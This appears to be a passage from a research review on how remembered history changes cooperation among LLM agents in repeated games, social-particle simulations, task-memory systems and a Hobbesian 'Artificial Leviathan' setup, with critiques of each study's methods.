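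Some of the results without reasoning also look wrong. Gemma-3-12B's contribution rate in the Public Goods Game was 0% with two remembered rounds, 79.2% with three and 0% with five. Several other models' rates also jumped at three rounds, to roughly what they were with reasoning. The simplest explanation is that the agents in the three-round condition did reason. The comparison at eighty rounds doesn't depend on the three-round results.

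### Training Mistral-7B to think ahead

The researchers used fine-tuning to test whether forward-looking reasoning protects cooperation or just accompanies it, which the word counts could not establish. They chose Mistral-7B, whose cooperation had declined in all four games, and trained it on forward-looking reasoning by other agents.

The researchers began with texts that six models had written in the Public Goods Game and kept those that contained forward-looking terms. Llama-3.3-70B then scored 12,000 of these from 0 to 10 for forward-looking content, coherence and specific use of the history. The researchers selected texts with high scores, checked the vocabulary again and removed many that began alike. This left 1,843 examples, of which they used 1,751 for training. They trained a small set of added parameters (a LoRA adapter) and left the original parameters unchanged.

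| Game | Original model, 80 rounds | Fine-tuned model, 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 85.3% | 100.0% |
| Public Goods Game | 50.3% | 99.9% |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 16.6% | 95.9% |
| Trust Game | 34.8% | 100.0% |

This was a large change from a small amount of training, and it carried over to three games that were not in the training data. Scores on general tests of mathematics, knowledge and programming barely changed.

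However, 98% of the selected texts ended in a decision to cooperate, even though the researchers ignored the chosen action when selecting them. The model trained on these texts may have learned to think about the future, to cooperate, or both. A useful control would be to train another copy on texts that focus on the past but end in cooperation just as often. If that copy cooperated as much as the first, forward-looking reasoning would not be the explanation.

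The transfer to other games is some evidence against the simplest version of this objection, that the model only learned to output a label. The cooperative action was A0 in the training data and is also A0 in the Trust Game. In the Traveler's Dilemma, the cooperative action is A3 and A0 is the least cooperative claim, but the fine-tuned model still chose A3 most of the time. However, a general habit of picking whichever option the rules present as good for everybody would also transfer, whether or not the model considered the future.

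The Traveler's Dilemma was also the game in which the fine-tuned model was least reliable. Its cooperation averaged 81.7%, 74.4% and 86.4% with 5, 20 and 40 remembered rounds, but cooperation collapsed in 12–25% of runs as the two agents undercut each other. Fine-tuning made this undercutting less common in this game but did not stop it once it had begun.

### Cooperation with an exploiter

An agent that cooperates in every round does well with copies of itself but badly against a partner that always defects. If the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs are 3 for exploiting, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited, the cooperator earns nothing over 100 rounds and the defector earns 300. Tit-for-tat is exploited only in the first round, so it earns 99 against the same defector, who earns 102.

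*The Memory Curse* did not test any of its models, including the fine-tuned one, against a fixed exploiter, so it is unclear whether the training produced an agent that forgives mistakes or one that cooperates unconditionally. The 100% cooperation rate among copies is consistent with both. Playing the fine-tuned model against one program that defects once and another that always defects would distinguish them. A good agent should soon return to cooperating with the first and stop cooperating with the second.

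Monoli and colleagues tested agents against a program that always defected, and found that memory helped the agents protect themselves. All the agents that could see the game's history cooperated in the first round. Among those whose history the researchers later left intact, only 4% cooperated in the second round, after a single defection. Agents without history cooperated in roughly 25 to 42% of rounds, and each time they earned nothing while the program received the highest payoff in the game. The quick retaliation that keeps two copies of a model defecting against each other is a sensible defence against a constant defector.

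Cooperation rates alone are therefore a poor target when choosing how much an agent should remember. Replacing bad memories with invented good ones raised cooperation, but it would also make an agent cooperate more with a partner who was cheating it.

### Task agents that copy their own records

Agents can repeat what is in their memory even when they have no partner to retaliate against. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied agents that store each task with how they carried it out, and retrieve the most similar past tasks as examples for the next one. They found that when a new task closely resembles a retrieved one, the agent's output tends to closely resemble the stored output, including its mistakes. They call this the experience-following property. If the program then stores the new output, the same mistake can spread to later tasks.

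The figures here come from the preprint of *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025), which tested agents that ran mostly on GPT-4o-mini. One agent wrote code to answer questions about patients' records, another planned a car's path, and a third identified attacks on networks of connected devices.

To see how errors spread, the researchers retrieved the same examples for the driving agent but replaced its stored paths with correct ones. This resembles the invented rounds in the Trust Game, except that the replacements here were true. From the start, the agent did better with the corrected examples. The gap between the two versions grew over time if the program stored every result, or every result that a language model approved. It closed if the program stored only results that passed a strict check, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent using its own paths did slightly better than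 the one using corrected paths.

Choosing what to store therefore mattered more than storing a lot. With the lenient check by a language model, the medical agent accumulated 1,881 records and answered 31.4% of questions correctly. With the strict check, it accumulated 1,012 and answered 38.9% correctly.

Xiong and colleagues also compared rules for deleting records. Periodic deletion removes records that the agent has seldom retrieved during a given period. History-based deletion removes records that the agent has retrieved more than a set number of times if the tasks they were used for went badly on average. The evaluations of later tasks therefore also test older memories, without a separate evaluation. A combined rule uses both criteria. The table gives the results with the strict check, with the number of records left in brackets.

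| Deletion rule | Medical questions | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9% (1,012) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |
| Periodic | 39.0% (302) | 50.9% (467) | 61.8% (148) |
| History-based | 42.7% (784) | 51.8% (846) | 67.7% (755) |
| Combined | 42.9% (248) | 49.8% (323) | 63.5% (82) |

Much of what the agents had stored was redundant, since periodic deletion removed most of the records with little loss of performance. History-based deletion removed fewer records but improved all three agents, because even an apparently correct record can be a misleading example for later tasks. However, this method depends on the quality of the evaluations. When a language model did the evaluating, history-based deletion lowered accuracy on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%, apparently because the model sometimes discarded useful records.

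For both these agents and the players in *The Memory Curse*, a bad record tends to produce more bad records. But deleting a wrong answer about a patient loses nothing of value, whereas a record of a defection may accurately describe a partner. With history-based deletion, Rosa's program would discard her memory of the broken trimmer if her conversations with Emil went badly whenever she recalled it. That would help if Emil has changed, but if he hasn't, she would lend him the saw without remembering the trimmer.

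## Social Particle Swarm: mobile agents with 0 to 3 remembered encounters

In the repeated games described so far, an agent that remembered a defection could retaliate or forgive, but it couldn't leave its partner. *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors* (Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki, 2026) lets agents leave. They move around a plane, play the Prisoner's Dilemma with whoever is nearby, and remember zero to three past encounters with each neighbour. Longer memory lowered cooperation, as it often did among fixed partners, but the decline began with the first remembered encounter.

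### Partners an agent can leave

The simulation builds on the Social Particle Swarm, an earlier model in which agents followed fixed rules. In the new version, 100 agents run on Gemini 2.0 Flash, the same model that Mehdizadeh and Hilbert used for their naming game. The agents move on a square 500 units wide, and an agent that crosses one edge reappears at the opposite edge. The distance between two agents represents how close their relationship is, and agents within 50 units of each other are neighbours. An agent can move up to 20 units in each of the 500 steps.

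At every step, each agent chooses to cooperate or defect, and the same choice applies to all its neighbours. The first number in each cell is the agent's payoff and the second is the neighbour's.

| | Neighbour cooperates | Neighbour defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 1, 1 | −2, 2 |
| **Agent defects** | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

The program divides each payoff by 1 plus the distance between the two agents, then adds up the results for all neighbours. Mutual cooperation is worth 1/2 point at a distance of 1, but only 1/21 at a distance of 20. Closer relationships therefore bring larger gains and losses. Two agents that both defect lose points, whereas an agent with no neighbours scores 0, so being alone is better than staying among defectors.

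The prompt includes the agent's position and score, and the distance, direction and current choice of every neighbour. If the agent has a memory, the prompt also lists its last one, two or three encounters with each neighbour, including both players' choices and the agent's payoff. The agent is instructed to maximise its cumulative payoff. Each choice has a 3% chance of being flipped, so an agent that always tries to cooperate sometimes defects.

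Memory length here counts encounters with a particular neighbour, not steps. If Rosa and Emil stay close, three encounters cover only the last three steps. If Emil defects and then moves away, the defection stays in Rosa's record of him until they meet again, which could be hundreds of steps later.

### Cooperation with and without personalities

In the main experiment, each agent also had a personality, given as scores from 0 to 1 for openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The program drew these scores at random around an average of 0.5. Hishiki and colleagues ran this version ten times at each memory length, and a version without personalities three times. The table gives the average cooperation rates.

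| Memory length | With personalities | Without personalities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.9% | 96.2% |
| 1 | 26.0% | 83.4% |
| 2 | 13.9% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 7.8% | 50.9% |

Cooperation fell with each additional remembered encounter in both versions. If these rates count choices after the random flips, a group that always tried to cooperate would have a rate of 97%, so the agents with neither personalities nor memory cooperated about as much as possible.

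Personalities made little difference without memory, but lowered cooperation by 57 percentage points when agents remembered one encounter. Personalities may create a few early defectors, whose defections then enter everyone else's records. At a memory length of 1, agreeable agents cooperated more (a correlation of 0.55) and neurotic agents cooperated less (−0.23). But the personality text might also make the model more cautious, whatever the scores are. Giving every agent a score of 0.5 on all five traits would separate these explanations, because the text would remain but the agents would no longer differ. More runs without personalities would also help, since three are too few to measure the gap precisely.

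The agents tended to act in character. Extraverted agents moved around more (0.58), while agreeable ones moved less (−0.22) and had more neighbours (0.21). This partly matches an earlier experiment in which people played the same kind of game. The main exception was neuroticism, since neurotic people often switched between cooperating and defecting, whereas neurotic agents switched slightly less than other agents and kept their distance from them. A group can therefore lose most of its cooperation while its members still express their assigned personalities.

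### Stable, cyclical and scattered groups

The original rule-based model produced three typical group states, and the agents with personalities showed all three as memory length increased. Without memory, a mixed population soon formed clusters of cooperators, which merged into one large, stable cluster. With one remembered encounter, clusters kept forming and then collapsing when defectors invaded them. With two, some groups of cooperators appeared early but gradually broke up. With three, the population quickly scattered into isolated defectors.

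| Memory length | Group state | Average number of neighbours | Volatility of the cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stable clusters | 17.6 | 4.5 points |
| 1 | Clusters that form and collapse | 3.8 | 10.8 points |
| 2 | Gradual scattering | 2.7 | 10.2 points |
| 3 | Scattered defectors | 2.5 | 4.6 points |

If the agents were spread over the plane at random, each would have about 3.1 neighbours (99 × π × 50² / 500²). Agents that remembered two or three encounters had fewer, which suggests that they were avoiding each other.

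Volatility measures how stable a group's cooperation is, which is one sense of consistency. It is the standard deviation of the cooperation rate over the steps of a run, averaged across runs. It was highest when agents remembered one encounter. Agents that remembered three cooperated least, but their cooperation rate was almost as steady as that of agents with no memory.

This pattern arises partly because a rate close to 0 or 100% has less room to vary. If each of 100 agents cooperated independently with a fixed chance of 26%, the group's rate would have a standard deviation of 4.4 points. With a chance of 7.8%, it would be 2.7 points. The observed 10.8 points at a memory length of 1 are well above what chance would produce, so the cycles are probably real. However, volatility alone can't establish that there are cycles, because a steady decline over the run also raises it. Such a decline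 may explain much of the volatility at a memory length of 2.

Some of the movement was not a response to other agents. Defectors tended to drift left and cooperators towards the upper right, although no direction on this plane has any advantage. Hishiki and colleagues suspect that the model picks certain angles more often when it has to name one. Such a bias could affect the groups, because cooperators that drift the same way stay together and separate from defectors, regardless of what they remember.

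### Does the model read its memories negatively?

Agents explained each decision in a sentence or two. To find out how they interpreted their memories, Hishiki and colleagues used a small language model to rate the emotional tone of sentences from these explanations, from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). The average rating over the full runs fell from about 0.85 without memory to about −0.45 with three remembered encounters. The researchers conclude that Gemini interprets its memories more negatively as the record gets longer, and compare the result to the punishment trap.

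But the tone could simply reflect what had happened, since an agent surrounded by defectors has bad news to report. The researchers repeated the analysis for the first 30 steps, before the groups had settled. The average still fell, from about 0.4 without memory to −0.09, which is close to neutral, with three remembered encounters. This is weak evidence about how the agents interpreted events, because cooperation could already differ between the groups within 30 steps.

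Another problem is that the prompt asks the agent for its movement and choice before its reasoning. A language model writes its answer from beginning to end, so the explanation came after the decision and may be a justification made up to fit it. A cleaner test would show the model the last one or the last three encounters from a fixed set and ask for its choice many times. This would remove the population's influence on the result and measure the model's choices rather than how its explanations sound.

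### Why some memory helped fixed partners but not mobile ones

In *The Memory Curse*, average cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma rose from 43% with no memory to 98% with two remembered rounds. In the Social Particle Swarm, where mobile agents have personalities, it fell from 90% to 14% over the same range. The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the opposite results, but no one has tested any of these differences separately.

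"No memory" means different things in the two settings. Fixed partners without memory knew nothing about each other, so they could not reward cooperation. Mobile agents without memory could still see what every neighbour was currently doing, so they could approach cooperators and copy them. In that respect, their condition is closer to remembering one round than to remembering none. This could explain why they cooperated so much without memory, but not why remembering a single encounter reduced cooperation so much.

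The freedom to leave could explain more of it. Two fixed partners who defect against each other will meet again in the next round, and either can try to repair the relationship. Mobile agents can avoid further losses by moving apart, but then neither can replace the bad encounter in the other's memory. A mobile agent also cannot retaliate against just one neighbour. In an example Hishiki and colleagues use to illustrate the prompt, an agent has a cooperating neighbour 20 units away and a defecting one 10 units away. The agent scores 1/21 − 2/11 ≈ −0.13 if it cooperates and 2/21 − 1/11 ≈ 0.004 if it defects. It moves away from the defector and switches to defection, so the cooperating neighbour now has a defection in its record too.

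The random flips give agents defections to remember even when everyone means to cooperate, whereas many of the fixed partners cooperated from the first round and never saw a defection. In a cluster of such cooperators where each agent has 17.6 neighbours, an agent with three remembered encounters would see about 53 of its neighbours' past choices. At a flip rate of 3%, about 1.6 of these would be accidental defections, and roughly 80% of prompts would contain at least one. A model that cannot overlook an occasional defection would therefore rarely cooperate. But agents without memory also saw accidental defections among their neighbours' current choices and still cooperated, so the flips can't be the whole explanation.

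The personality prompts clearly affected the size of the decline in cooperation but not its direction, because cooperation also fell without them. The remaining possible explanation is the model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. It also cooperated very little in Affonso's games, so it may be unusually unforgiving whenever it has a record of past play. The first version of Hishiki and colleagues' paper also tested a second model, Gemma 3:4b, but the revised version omits those results pending validation, so the effect of memory on mobile agents is currently known for only one model.

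### The same persona as prose, a list or a table

The large effect of personalities may depend partly on how a designer writes them. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, tested this in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with 30 runs per condition. They wrote the same personality, a strategic player who wants to maximise its long-term payoff and looks for weaknesses in its opponent, as a short paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, their cooperation rate was 76 percentage points lower with the list than with the paragraph.

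The same team's more detailed follow-up, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), reports almost the same drop, from 98.2% to 23.0%. The next table gives the change for each of the four models when it played a copy of itself.

| Model | From paragraph to list | From paragraph to table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 points | −1.2 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 points | −14.3 points |
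| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 points | −36.0 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 points | −7.7 points |

The wording also changed slightly between formats. For example, the paragraph ends with "while staying competitive", and the list has a separate item about being strategic and competitive. The change in wording can't explain the result for GPT-5.2. The table repeats the list's four items word for word, with a label in front of each, but cooperation was 74 points higher with the table than with the list.

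Testing an agent only against a copy of itself can hide a large difference in behaviour between two personas. GPT-5.2's cooperation rate differed by 1.2 percentage points between the paragraph and table personas when it played a copy, but by an average of 58.9 percentage points against four fixed programs, such as tit-for-tat and constant defection. Against an opponent that always cooperated, GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points more per round with the table. Cooperating with that opponent earns 3 points and exploiting it earns 5, so the agent must have cooperated in practically every round with the paragraph and in practically none with the table.

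This result is odd because an agent in its first round has no history to show whether it is facing a program or a copy of itself. If it defects against one and cooperates with the other from the start, something else in its prompt must differ. The published histories refer to an "opponent" in games against programs and an "other agent" in games between copies, and this small difference in wording might be enough to explain the result.

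Changing the format of the history (a table or sentences, with or without summary statistics) had much less effect. The largest significant change in cooperation between copies was 6.2 points, in GPT-5.2. But Ye and colleagues ran this test with the paragraph persona, which made GPT-5.2 cooperate almost all the time, so its histories contained hardly any defections. A record of steady cooperation probably reads much the same in any format. The test would be more informative with the list persona, whose histories contained many defections.

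Ye and colleagues varied memory length in a simulated social network, though not in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the network, 100 agents with fixed opinions about regulating AI replied to and reposted each other for 15 rounds. Extending the memory window from two rounds to four made agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash interact more with others who shared their opinion. The increase was between 0.06 and 0.09 on a scale where 0 is random mixing and 1 is complete separation. GPT-5.2 showed no significant change.

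Hishiki and colleagues described the agents' personalities in a single format, as numbers in a structured list. A different format might have made the gap between agents with and without personalities much smaller, or larger. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a later version of the model they used, was moderately sensitive to format in the audit. This objection applies less to the decline in cooperation among agents without any personality text, although that result also comes from one set of instructions.

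### Artificial Leviathan: remembering lost fights

In an older simulation, agents with longer memory stopped fighting sooner. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Leviathan*, put nine agents running on GPT-3.5 Turbo into a world with little food. Each day an agent could farm, trade, donate or rob another agent. The victim of a robbery could either resist or concede and become the robber's subordinate in exchange for protection. The researchers modelled this on Thomas Hobbes's theory that people escape a war of all against all by submitting to a sovereign. They counted a commonwealth as established once every other agent had submitted, directly or through others, to the same agent.

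Agents normally remembered the last 30 actions involving them. Dai and colleagues shortened this to 20 actions, 10 actions or one day. Across 83 runs, groups with longer memories tended to form a commonwealth sooner, with a correlation of −0.38 between memory length and the time it took. With a memory of one day, agents kept repeating aggressive actions and did not form a commonwealth.

The correlation is less solid than a total of 83 runs would imply. Each changed setting had three runs, so only about nine runs can have had a shortened memory. Most of the others varied something else, such as the agents' aggressiveness or the size of the group.

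The instructions also caused much of the effect. When somebody tried to rob an agent, its prompt told it to concede only if it had already lost to that robber many times. An agent that remembers only one day can't recall many defeats, so it keeps fighting if it follows the instructions. The experiment therefore shows that agents need memory to follow a rule about the past, but not that they would have worked out for themselves that submitting is worthwhile.

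Robbery fell from 39% of all actions before a commonwealth formed to 4% afterwards, but this does not show that agents cooperated as equals, because the rules prevented subordinates from attacking or resisting their superior. In another variation, the program erased an agent's memory whenever the agent became a superior or a subordinate. The commonwealth then took 36 days to form instead of 21, yet agents robbed each other less both before and after it formed. How quickly a group forms a commonwealth is therefore a poor measure of how peacefully its members behave.
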